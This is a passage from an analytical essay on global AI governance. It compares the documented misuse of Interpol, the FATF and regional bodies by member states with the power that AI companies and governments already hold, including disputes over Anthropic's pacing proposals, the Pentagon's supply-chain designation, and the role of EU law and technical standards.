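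After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to go almost anywhere, and it assigned the nuclear inspections to the IAEA, which already had trained staff and tested methods. Those exceptional powers lapsed when the Council ended the mission in 2007. The Council might make a similar choice after an AI disaster. If the US and China wanted controls, the Council would need an organisation to run them, and would probably turn to one that already had tests, thresholds and trained staff. Critics therefore have good reason to read an advisory body's technical standards closely, since a later Council resolution could make them compulsory for every state without a veto.

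## Look at how international bodies have been misused

An international body can help a powerful government even if it has no army and makes no binding rules. Interpol cannot arrest anyone, but governments have used its police alerts to jail exiles. They have also used standards against terrorist financing to silence charities, though the organisation that sets those standards cannot pass laws.

### Interpol and the pursuit of exiles

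Interpol connects the police forces of 196 countries. Its best-known tool is the red notice, in which one country asks police everywhere to find a person and hold them pending extradition. A red notice is not an arrest warrant, so each country decides how to respond. Interpol's constitution forbids it from engaging in political activities.

Idris Hasan, a Uyghur campaigner, left China in 2012. In July 2021, Moroccan police detained him at Casablanca airport because of a red notice that China had requested. Interpol cancelled the notice a month later, but Morocco kept him in jail for 43 months, according to Tatlow (2026), in *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'*. Interpol let the request through but corrected its mistake fairly quickly, and China and Morocco were responsible for the rest of what happened to him.

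In January 2026, a leak to the BBC and the French investigative outlet Disclose showed how common such requests might be. Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes* reported that about 86,000 red notices are in circulation and fewer than a tenth are public, which means many people discover theirs at an airport. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* reported that Russia had the most red notices in September 2024, with 4,817, followed by Peru and Tajikistan. Democracies occasionally misuse the system too. The anti-whaling activist Paul Watson waited 13 years for Interpol to delete a notice that Japan had requested.

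Nobody outside Interpol can calculate what share of notices are abusive. In 2024 its reviewers found 2,462 red notices and similar alerts that broke its rules. Its complaints body, the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, received a record 2,586 admissible requests that year and upheld about 60 per cent of the requests for deletion (McHenry and Kamara, 2025, *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara*). The 60 per cent includes cases where the country behind the alert never answered the commission's questions. In the harder cases, which the commission decided in session, 65 per cent of the alerts complied with the rules. People who complain are also more likely than others to have a good case.

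Disclose counted at least 322 people who had their files removed in 2024, equal to about 0.4 per cent of the red notices in circulation. The true rate of abuse is probably higher, because many targets don't know about their notice or can't afford a lawyer.

Red notices are also the channel that Interpol checks most carefully. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (2026) describes three channels:

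| Channel | Volume | What Interpol checks |
|---|---|---|
| Notices, which Interpol publishes | 27,525 in 2025 | Every red notice, before publication |
| Diffusions, which one country sends directly to others | 30,015 in 2025 | Most of them, but only after other countries have received them |
| Direct messages between national bureaus | Tens of millions a year | Nothing, unless a participant copies it in or gives permission, or it learns of a possible breach |

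Governments have used Interpol channels with fewer safeguards when red notices might fail. In February 2023, Russia's Interpol bureau messaged Armenia and Germany to ask for information about Armen Aramyan without mentioning that he was a journalist in exile, according to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*. Belarus reported an opposition figure's car as stolen, and police arrested her on the border between Albania and Greece in August 2024. Interpol later removed 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from its database.

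Interpol has made real reforms. In 2016 it set up a unit to review notices, and in 2017 a new statute for its complaints commission took effect. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Interpol required its headquarters to approve every Russian notice and diffusion. Between January and April 2024 it blocked 14 Russian requests, seven of them against the prosecutor and judges of the International Criminal Court. Member states later paid for more staff at the complaints commission. They also gave the secretariat 45 days to tell the commission whether Interpol holds data on a complainant, a step that had sometimes taken six months.

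But the same member states have weakened oversight. In 2024 they voted to stop the secretariat from reading direct messages without permission or a sign of a breach, and in 2025 they put a similar limit on the complaints commission. *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) says the 2025 changes may also make the commission wait for the secretariat's own review, which has no firm deadline, before it acts on a complaint. Magri and Grossman are lawyers who specialise in such cases, so they have an interest in stronger rights of complaint, but the text of the amendments supports their main point. Disclose reports that Interpol has also recently eased its checks on Russia.

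An Interpol spokesperson told Tatlow that the organisation reviews every request carefully. Its data rules forbid publishing figures for individual countries, and it doesn't say which countries it has restricted because publicity could damage police cooperation. Secrecy makes sense for a live investigation, but it is much harder to justify for a country's annual total, which would identify nobody and would show which governments' requests fail most often.

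Member states also choose Interpol's leaders. Stephen Kavanagh, a British candidate for secretary general in 2024, campaigned on preventing the abuse of red notices. The executive committee, which included China, did not put him forward, according to UDN's *中國再度入選國際刑警組織執委會 2026年大會香港舉行*. His campaign may not have been the reason, but the states a reformer would restrain help decide who gets the job.

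One case does concern Interpol's own officials. Disclose's *Moldovan affair* reported that France is prosecuting Vitalie Pirlog, a former chairman of Interpol's complaints commission, over an alleged scheme to help wanted people get their names removed from Interpol's files. If prosecutors are right, the scheme benefited fugitives with money and also relied on officials in Moldova.

Interpol's powers grew again in November 2026, when members voted 114 to 0, with three abstentions, to make the silver notice permanent. This alert asks other countries to trace a suspect's assets. The lawyer Ben Keith told Tatlow that the silver notice has fewer checks than a red notice and can lead banks to freeze accounts for months or years. Kratsios warned about this kind of mandate growth, but the members chose it openly, after a pilot of nearly two years.

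### Financial standards and civic groups

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created it in 1989, and more than 200 jurisdictions now belong to its network. The FATF has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. It grades countries on how well they follow its standards and puts those with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list".

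Investors pay attention to that list. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. A government can therefore tell its parliament, sometimes correctly, that a new law is needed to avoid serious economic damage.

Recommendation 8, which the FATF issued in 2001, asks countries to prevent terrorists from using charities and other non-profit organisations to raise or move money. Some governments have passed much broader laws in its name, subjecting groups to intrusive supervision, cutting off their funds or dissolving them. The FATF acknowledged in its *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) that countries had justified such restrictions as "FATF compliance", in some cases intentionally.

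The British think tank RUSI investigated the intentional cases. RUSI's *Suppression Laundering* covers 126 targets in 34 countries between 2013 and 2023. Half were not non-profit organisations at all, but individual activists, journalists, opposition politicians and a few business people. Governments used four main tools, each of which grew out of an FATF standard:

- Financial intelligence units collected bank records on critics who were under no formal investigation.
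- Prosecutors brought weak charges of money laundering or terrorist financing, and kept people in detention before trial.
- Officials froze accounts on mere suspicion, and courts failed to hear the appeals.
- Governments asked other countries for an exile's bank details, or for extradition.

In the worst case, a government in Southeast Asia executed an opposition figure in July 2022 on charges that included terrorist financing. Most of the governments in RUSI's study were autocratic or partly autocratic, but a handful were democracies. The study used known cases rather than a random sample, so it shows how misuse works but not how often it happens.

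Türkiye's FATF grade improved while its civic groups faced more restrictions. FATF's *Turkey's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019) rated the country only partially compliant with Recommendation 8. In December 2020, its parliament passed a law whose title referred to the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but which also allowed the interior minister to suspend civic association officials who faced terrorism charges. By 2023, FATF's *Türkiye's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* rated the country largely compliant. ICNL, which studies the law on civic groups, still describes a shrinking civic space in which only 1.5 per cent of registered associations work on rights and advocacy.

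The FATF did not cause most of this, since Türkiye had already closed more than a thousand associations by emergency decree after the 2016 coup attempt. But the FATF's standards gave the government a respectable reason for a further restriction, and one that foreign governments were reluctant to criticise.

The FATF has revised Recommendation 8 twice. The 2023 version responded to what FATF's *Non-profit organisations* calls "misapplication and misinterpretation". The new guidance excludes research and advocacy groups from the definition of a non-profit organisation, according to RUSI's *FATF's Recommendation 8*. The FATF has also criticised India, a powerful member. In 2024 it praised India's technical compliance but told it to apply its measures only to non-profits at real risk, according to Patel's *Why FATF is key to India's security*.

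In June 2025, the FATF adopted a procedure for investigating harm to non-profits. A member must raise the complaint, and another member, a member of a regional partner body, the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank must support it. Neither non-profits nor the UN's independent human rights experts can start the procedure, according to the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *Key Outcomes from the June 2025 FATF Plenary Impacting Civil Society* (2025). A persecuted charity therefore needs a member and a second backer to accuse a government they may have to work with on other matters.

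Just Security's *Rethinking Risk* doubts that clearer wording will stop a government that misuses the standard on purpose. RUSI proposes that the FATF treat such misuse as a failure to comply. Repression could then lower a country's grade, and the FATF's influence comes from its grades. This seems the most promising remedy, but it would require FATF assessors to judge whether a prosecution was political, which is much more intrusive than checking whether a law exists. In this case, limiting misuse by members would require giving the FATF more power.

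### Surveillance powers in the cybercrime convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime began as a Russian proposal. In 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on a treaty, over the objections of the United States and the European Union. Western governments then joined the negotiations, and the Assembly adopted the text without a vote in December 2024. More than 60 countries signed it in Hanoi the following October.

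The dispute is mainly about the convention's scope. Members must let their police preserve and search data, collect information about communications as they happen, and, in serious cases, intercept the content of messages. Several of these powers apply to any crime that leaves electronic evidence, not only to hacking or online fraud. Members must also help one another gather evidence of serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that punishes criticism of its leader with four years in prison could therefore ask other members for a critic's data.

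Defenders of the convention point to its safeguards. Members must respect human rights, and a country may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions. Iran tried to remove a clause saying that the convention does not permit suppressing human rights, but lost the vote 102 to 23, with 26 abstentions. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which supported the negotiations, argues that police need a quick and lawful way to share evidence of crimes such as online child abuse.

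The safeguards are weaker than they may sound because they rely heavily on each country's own law. A democracy can refuse a suspicious request, but nothing forces an autocracy to refuse one from an ally. Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation also object that governments can keep a request secret, so its target may never be able to challenge it.

Even so, many of these powers are not new. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention also requires members to allow searches and interception, and it covers electronic evidence of other crimes. But most of its members answer to the European Court of Human Rights, a check the UN convention does not require. The UN convention takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it, so its critics are predicting misuse, while critics of Interpol and the FATF can point to documented cases.

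### Organisations that help autocrats survive

Interpol's record is evidence of repression, but it is little evidence of whether rulers stay in power longer. Maria Debre studied that question in *Clubs of Autocrats* (2022), using data on authoritarian governments from 1946 to 2010. She compared how long they lasted with how authoritarian the other members of their regional organisations were. Governments in more authoritarian organisations were more likely to survive, mainly because they were better protected against democratic challenges such as mass protest. Membership did not protect them against military coups.

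Christina Cottiero and Stephan Haggard similarly found in *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule* (2023) that involvement in more authoritarian organisations made political liberalisation less likely. Such organisations can provide members with money, security assistance and election observers who approve a doubtful vote, and can protect them from outside criticism.

Regional organisations have sometimes sent forces to help governments facing unrest. In March 2011, about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates entered Bahrain as part of a Gulf Cooperation Council force, while the Bahraini monarchy was suppressing mass protests. In January 2022, the Collective Security Treaty Organisation sent about 2,500 troops, most of them Russian, to Kazakhstan during violent unrest. In both cases, a powerful neighbour supplied most of the force, and acting through the organisation made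 the intervention look like a collective decision.

This research comes closer to measuring entrenchment than the evidence on Interpol or the FATF, but the causation could run the other way, because autocrats who are already secure may choose to join organisations with one another. Who belongs to an organisation also matters more than whether it exists. After Yahya Jammeh lost an election in the Gambia, members of ECOWAS, the West African regional organisation, wanted the result to stand. They sent troops into the country in January 2017 to make him leave office, and he went into exile.

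A worldwide AI body would include both democracies and autocracies, so Debre's findings do not apply directly to it. They would apply better to an AI organisation that autocracies founded for themselves, especially if its members shared surveillance systems or agreed not to shelter one another's dissidents.

### How officials gain authority

Both governments and international officials shape these bodies. In a 1999 article and their book *Rules for the World* (2004), the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore explained why these officials can have influence that no treaty gives them. States delegate tasks to them, and people defer to them when they seem expert, impartial and committed to a good cause. Officials then classify problems, decide what terms such as "refugee" mean in practice, and spread rules that governments come to regard as normal.

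This authority can grow a great deal. The UN refugee agency started work in 1951 with a three-year mandate, mainly to help people displaced in Europe, and later became a permanent agency that works worldwide. States approved and paid for this expansion, though, because new refugees kept needing help.

Barnett and Finnemore also asked why such organisations act against their own purpose, and they blame habits and rules more than ambition. Staff can start to treat a procedure as the goal, apply one rule to very different countries, or make exceptions so often that they seem normal. In the 1990s, the refugee agency increasingly favoured sending people home, and it helped return Rohingya refugees from Bangladesh to Burma although many did not go freely. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, UN officials clung to peacekeeping rules about consent and neutrality that made little sense while one side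 was massacring civilians.

The FATF fits this explanation well. According to its own 2021 synopsis, most assessments did not consider whether a country's measures against non-profits were proportionate. Assessors could follow their method correctly and still reward a repressive law. Interpol fits it less well, because its complaints commission asked for more resources to deal with misuse, while member states limited what the commission could read.

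An AI body that decided what counts as a frontier model or a serious incident would carry the same risk. Its officials could cause harm by choosing a bad definition, even if none of them wanted power.

### Does UN work on AI strengthen the companies?

Critics of the UN's work on AI object instead that it helps the companies that already dominate the technology. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) examined the scientific panel's preliminary report, published shortly before the Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July. The panel warns that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may "gain access to AI while losing practical control" over it. It also promotes the rapid spread of AI in health, education and farming, and proposes a Global AI Fund to help poorer countries take part.

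McNeil argues that these aims conflict. A country can build its own data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. If the leading companies contribute computing power, models or training to the fund, they may gain long-term customers.

Dependence on a few suppliers is a real problem, but McNeil doesn't measure how much the UN adds to it. Many governments and businesses would buy these products without encouragement. A country that stayed away from AI would have little control over the technology either, and might lose useful services. The UN's fund could reduce dependence if it lets countries choose among suppliers and move their data and software elsewhere, but McNeil's criticism would be fair if the fund mainly hands out credits for one company's cloud.

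McNeil also accepts that the UN cannot make binding decisions to redistribute control over AI. So McNeil's complaint is partly that the UN is too weak to challenge the companies, which is nearly the opposite of Trump's complaint.

The companies' access to the Security Council is another concern. A former OECD official wrote in IPS Journal that technology executives dominated the September briefing, and that Yoshua Bengio was the only outside speaker who did not come from industry. Apart from member states' representatives, no women spoke, nor did anyone from civil society or the Global South. As a result, little of the briefing covered jobs, discrimination or unequal access to computing power. The Council could have invited Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the UN panel with Bengio.

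Executives who speak to the Council do not get a vote, and they know things about their systems that diplomats need to hear. Still, whoever describes a problem first can influence which solutions seem reasonable. The philosopher Coeckelbergh (2024) warned in *The case for global governance of AI* that large technology companies could end up monopolising the regulation of AI as well as its development. He objects that leaders such as Altman help to create the problem and then offer to sell the solution.

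Smaller countries may have little influence too. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that Western governments and large companies lead the design of AI rules, and that other countries then have to follow rules that may not suit them. They want wider participation rather than an end to global governance. Coeckelbergh also thinks global institutions could be more democratic than the UN is today.

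The companies have unusual access and useful expertise, but this does not yet amount to capture, because the UN has given them no control over its decisions.

### The benefits, and the bodies that stayed weak

The Interpol channels that endanger exiles also help police catch murderers. In September 2026, officers from 57 countries used Interpol to look for 180 fugitives wanted for serious crimes. They arrested 21 and located another 24, together a quarter of the total, according to The Standard's *INTERPOL operation leads to arrest of 21 international fugitives* (2026). National police forces now search Interpol's databases about 9 billion times a year.

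Results against dirty money are less impressive. *Crime asset alert goes permanent* (2026) reports that silver notices and diffusions covered assets worth $2.5 billion during the pilot, and that police traced or identified just over $55 million, or about 2 per cent. In The Standard's *Beyond geopolitical divides* (2026), Interpol's secretary general, Valdecy Urquiza, says that 99 per cent of criminal assets worldwide go unrecovered. These poor results are a reason to improve cooperation, but they also make it harder to justify alerts that could freeze an innocent person's account.

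Closing Interpol would not stop governments from pursuing exiles. Russia could still ask a friendly government for an arrest, and no central office could block the request or delete it later. But Russia would have to persuade countries one by one, without Interpol's name on the request. It is uncertain whether exiles would be safer, and the answer probably depends on how good Interpol's checks are.

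Many other international bodies never become strong enough to misuse. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray found that only about half of the international economic organisations she examined were working properly. Most of the others still existed but did little. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced more than 500 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 and found that over a third no longer existed.

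Powerful bodies can also lose support quickly. The World Trade Organization's appeals court stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025, after it imposed sanctions on their military rulers. According to IPS Journal, the OECD's agreement on a minimum tax for large companies unravelled when Trump withdrew the United States. Some of these failures left governments or companies freer to do as they liked, so a body's collapse does not necessarily spread power more widely.

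### Who misused the bodies

In almost all of these cases, the misuse came from member states. China requested the notice against Hasan, Morocco jailed him, and Türkiye's parliament wrote its own law on associations. The charges against Pirlog are the main exception, and they concern corruption rather than an attempt to rule. The bodies share responsibility, because they approved bad requests, graded laws carelessly or kept useful facts secret. But none of them seized power from its members. Interpol's members voted to give it a new alert, and they also voted to weaken its oversight of messages.

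The record therefore gives little support to the fear of takeover but strongly supports the fear of pretext, especially in the case of the FATF, which has admitted the problem. The evidence of capture is mixed. Autocrats clearly use some regional organisations to protect one another, but those organisations are often doing what their founders wanted. Russia has misused parts of Interpol without controlling all of it, and much of Interpol's work still serves its stated purpose.

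Interpol also helps a government reach people who have already left the country, which a mere pretext cannot do. This weakens the escape route in Caplan's argument. *Alerta roja para los opositores*, published in la diaria, cites a European Parliament finding that ten countries account for 80 per cent of cases of cross-border repression.

Some of the AI proposals would create similar opportunities for misuse. Amodei's notification system for serious incidents could help governments respond to a dangerous model, but a government might also report a critic's software as a threat and ask other countries to shut it down. A body that graded national AI laws could give governments the same excuse that the FATF does, especially if its assessors gave credit for strict controls on chatbots without asking whom those controls had silenced.

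## Compare the companies, governments and standards bodies that already set the rules

In most of the documented cases of misuse, a government did the harm and an international body made it easier. Without global AI bodies, governments and companies would keep making the rules by themselves. A fair comparison therefore means asking the same questions about governments and companies as about global bodies: what they control, who can remove their leaders, and how they have used their power.

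### What the companies control

The United States has about three-quarters of the compute behind the leading AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, according to estimates the UN's scientific panel published in July 2026 (The Next Web, *UN's first global AI science panel*, 2026). Companies based in those two countries also build most frontier models.

Companies own most of this hardware. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI reported the same national shares and found that companies owned 80 per cent of the computing power in its data, up from 40 per cent in 2019. These figures are rough because the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Universities have fallen far behind. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), an essay by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, notes that by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's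 AI Index tracked.

Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that governments can regulate markets and cut off supplies, but a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. The leading developers already have models and compute, two of the four assets that a group would need to rule without support.

The head of an AI company can be hard to remove, even for people with the legal right to do so. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. At Meta, the other shareholders cannot outvote Mark Zuckerberg because he holds a majority of the votes.

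Competition is a stronger check for now. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic says that the American frontier developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. A company with such a short lead has concentrated power but has not entrenched it. This would change if one developer gained a lasting lead, or if the law protected the current leaders from newcomers.

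### How companies influence the law

AI companies openly try to shape the rules that will apply to them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety practices. The company also drafted a federal proposal for mandatory testing and promised to back it with substantial funds. In its summary of that proposal, Anthropic asks Congress not to override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own framework.

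Other companies have lobbied for lighter rules. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself, according to a document that *TIME* published the following year. The EU's final AI Act did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, as OpenAI had wanted. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, and some governments also wanted lighter rules, so it is hard to say how much difference any one company made.

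Companies and their executives also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. This spending is good evidence that AI companies seek political influence, but weaker evidence of capture, because they are partly spending against one another.

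### The dispute over pacing

The charge of capture became much louder after September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this immediately.
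2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law restricts some agreements of this kind, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can find ways to verify it.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly in frontier AI and could slow down whenever they liked. His post, which Townhall reproduces in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), told them to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel".

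The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* explains how AI companies could profit from a cartel. They lose money because each must keep spending to stay ahead. If they all slowed down together, they could cut that spending without fear that a rival would overtake them. The article compares the evaluators to a rule that American railways once lobbied for, which made every company publish its rates. This stopped railways from secretly offering discounts, which kept prices up.

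The comparison with a cartel is good, but it doesn't reveal anyone's motive, because an agreement to slow down needs a way to catch cheats whether its purpose is safety or profit. A better sign of a cartel would be an agreement that also limited prices, divided up customers or kept out newcomers.

Amodei wrote in his September essay that people had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture before. His main answer to Sacks is that a voluntary slowdown leaves out any company that refuses to join, while regulation would cover all American frontier developers. A company that waits alone also loses time to its competitors. When Anthropic delayed work on its next model by at least six weeks, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. He has also written that the company often gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, though Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its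 own record.

Critics also object that regulation costs small companies proportionately more. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit, while a start-up cannot. Amodei's earlier proposal would exempt most start-ups because it requires testing only above a threshold of compute. But start-ups that grew large enough to challenge the leaders would face the cost, which might be considerable. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. A law that required evaluation on that scale would deter many challengers.

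Other critics think the September plan was too weak. The evaluators would work inside the companies they judged, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks who would pay them. He argues that if they earned far less than the engineers beside them, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earned as much, the money would come from funders with an interest in the company's success. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors have influence only because the law puts them there and banks face large fines. Without a legal mandate and fines, he expects the evaluators to be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts.

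Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly answers Karpf. It outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development in general and set a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The government could block training or releases. Amodei still rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

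VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture too. He said its fixed costs suited large developers with a single family of models and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This is a fair criticism of any version that covers small models, but it is weaker against a version with a high threshold. Some safety advocates do want to cover smaller models, though, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

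Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, raised a different objection, reported by Freedom Bunker, that Amodei writes for pages about controlling AI but never discusses controlling the officials who could shut it down. This objection becomes more serious as the plan gives government more of the force Karpf demands. Amodei's earlier proposal partly addressed it. The government would have been able to block a model only over four named risks, and protection against political favouritism would have been required, though the proposal did not explain what that protection would be.

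The critics' historical examples suggest how long capture might last. Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. Congress voted to deregulate the airlines in 1978. The American Conservative cites the National Recovery Administration, which let industries write their own codes during the Depression. The US Supreme Court struck down the system behind those codes in 1935, after less than two years. Companies gained unfair protection in both cases, but courts and legislators could still remove it.

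Critics in China object that such plans favour the United States. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run *Global Times* as saying that Amodei's proposal used "regulatory monopolies" to hold China back and exclude it from global AI governance. If so, an international agreement that China helped to write would favour the American companies less than American rules alone. But such an agreement would not help a start-up in either country if both governments agreed to protect their own leading companies.

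By early December, Congress had passed none of this. The companies clearly have an interest in the result and had taken their proposals to the White House, the Senate and the UN, but capture through a pacing law is still a prediction.

### What the US government can do to a company

The United States government has far more coercive power over frontier AI than any international body, partly because it controls exports. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, including many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips about 120 countries could import, while exempting 18 close allies. It would also have restricted exports of some models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, without which no one can run it.

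The countries facing these limits had no vote on them. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before most of it was due to take effect, but kept other controls on chips. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. A US election can therefore change many other countries' access to chips and AI models, and their governments can do little except bargain or look for other suppliers.

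Governments can also put pressure on a company through procurement, meaning what they buy and from whom. Anthropic objected to the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February 2026 Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. The power to make that designation is meant to protect military systems, and the government used it against a company that had publicly stated its restrictions.

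Two federal courts reached different conclusions about this, under different rules. In August, Rita Lin, a judge in California, found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent work the department considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think a contractor openly and honestly enforcing its restrictions was the kind of risk the law covered.

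According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government, so the courts have restrained the government only partly. The case is also relevant to the danger of AI-enabled coups, because a state that can punish suppliers for refusing certain uses may end up with only suppliers that refuse very little.

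The same government has asked much less of the companies on safety. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* describes four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do, and stop them from hacking other systems.
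2. A team inside the company checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain what powers it would have.

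The accord leaves room for later laws (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Until those laws exist, a company's own board is the highest authority under the accord. No public authority receives the audit reports or can impose a penalty (Görgen, 2026, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*). The auditors may find serious problems that voters and other governments never hear about.

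The government also examines some frontier models before release. Chesterman reports that companies take part voluntarily and that the benchmarking process is classified. Secrecy can keep dangerous findings from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat companies equally.

American states have been more willing to legislate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes them as laboratories testing different rules for frontier AI. This spreads power more widely than a single federal regulator would, and a mistake in one state need not bind the others. The disadvantage for developers is that states disagree about definitions and whom their laws should cover.

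### How EU law reaches other countries

The European Union sets rules for companies around the world without any world authority to enforce them. The AI Act applies to every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its offices are. It also applies to some AI systems outside the EU if people use their output in the EU.

Companies may then apply the same rules elsewhere. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and it can be cheaper to make one product that meets the strictest rules than to maintain several versions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect". It has worked well for data protection, where many countries have copied the EU's law. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that enthusiasts hoped the AI Act would have a similar influence.

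Developers outside Europe have to follow EU rules made by people they did not elect, but they can leave the EU market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of uncertainty about the rules. Only Europeans lost access. A global licensing body would be harder to avoid, because developers would have no market outside its rules.

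The EU can fine AI companies, but its power also depends on what they tell it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks this may be partly because the law is unclear about what companies must report.

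### Who writes technical standards

Many of the details that laws leave out end up in technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a private association with one national standards organisation from each member country. It has run a committee on AI with its sister organisation for electrical technology, the IEC, since 2017. A new standard normally goes through four stages:

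1. A member proposes the project, and the committee's members vote on whether to begin.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. National members comment on the draft, and the experts revise it.
4. The members vote on the final text. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

Each country has one vote at ISO, but the drafting favours whoever can afford to take part. ISO usually doesn't pay the experts who do it, so their employers cover their time and travel. A large company can send people to meetings for years, which few charities or small countries can do.

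The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose member governments hold the votes. More than a thousand companies, universities and other organisations also take part, and companies can propose and draft standards. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported on leaked documents in which Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Their suggested uses included police checks on people in public places and employers' checks on attendance.

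ITU standards are voluntary, but the *Financial Times* reported that countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy, partly because some governments lack the resources to write their own. Experts on human rights and data protection rarely attended the meetings. Companies that hoped to sell surveillance systems were therefore helping to define what a normal one was. This is good evidence that the companies influenced the rules, but it doesn't show how many sales resulted, because governments that feared unrest had their own reasons to buy.

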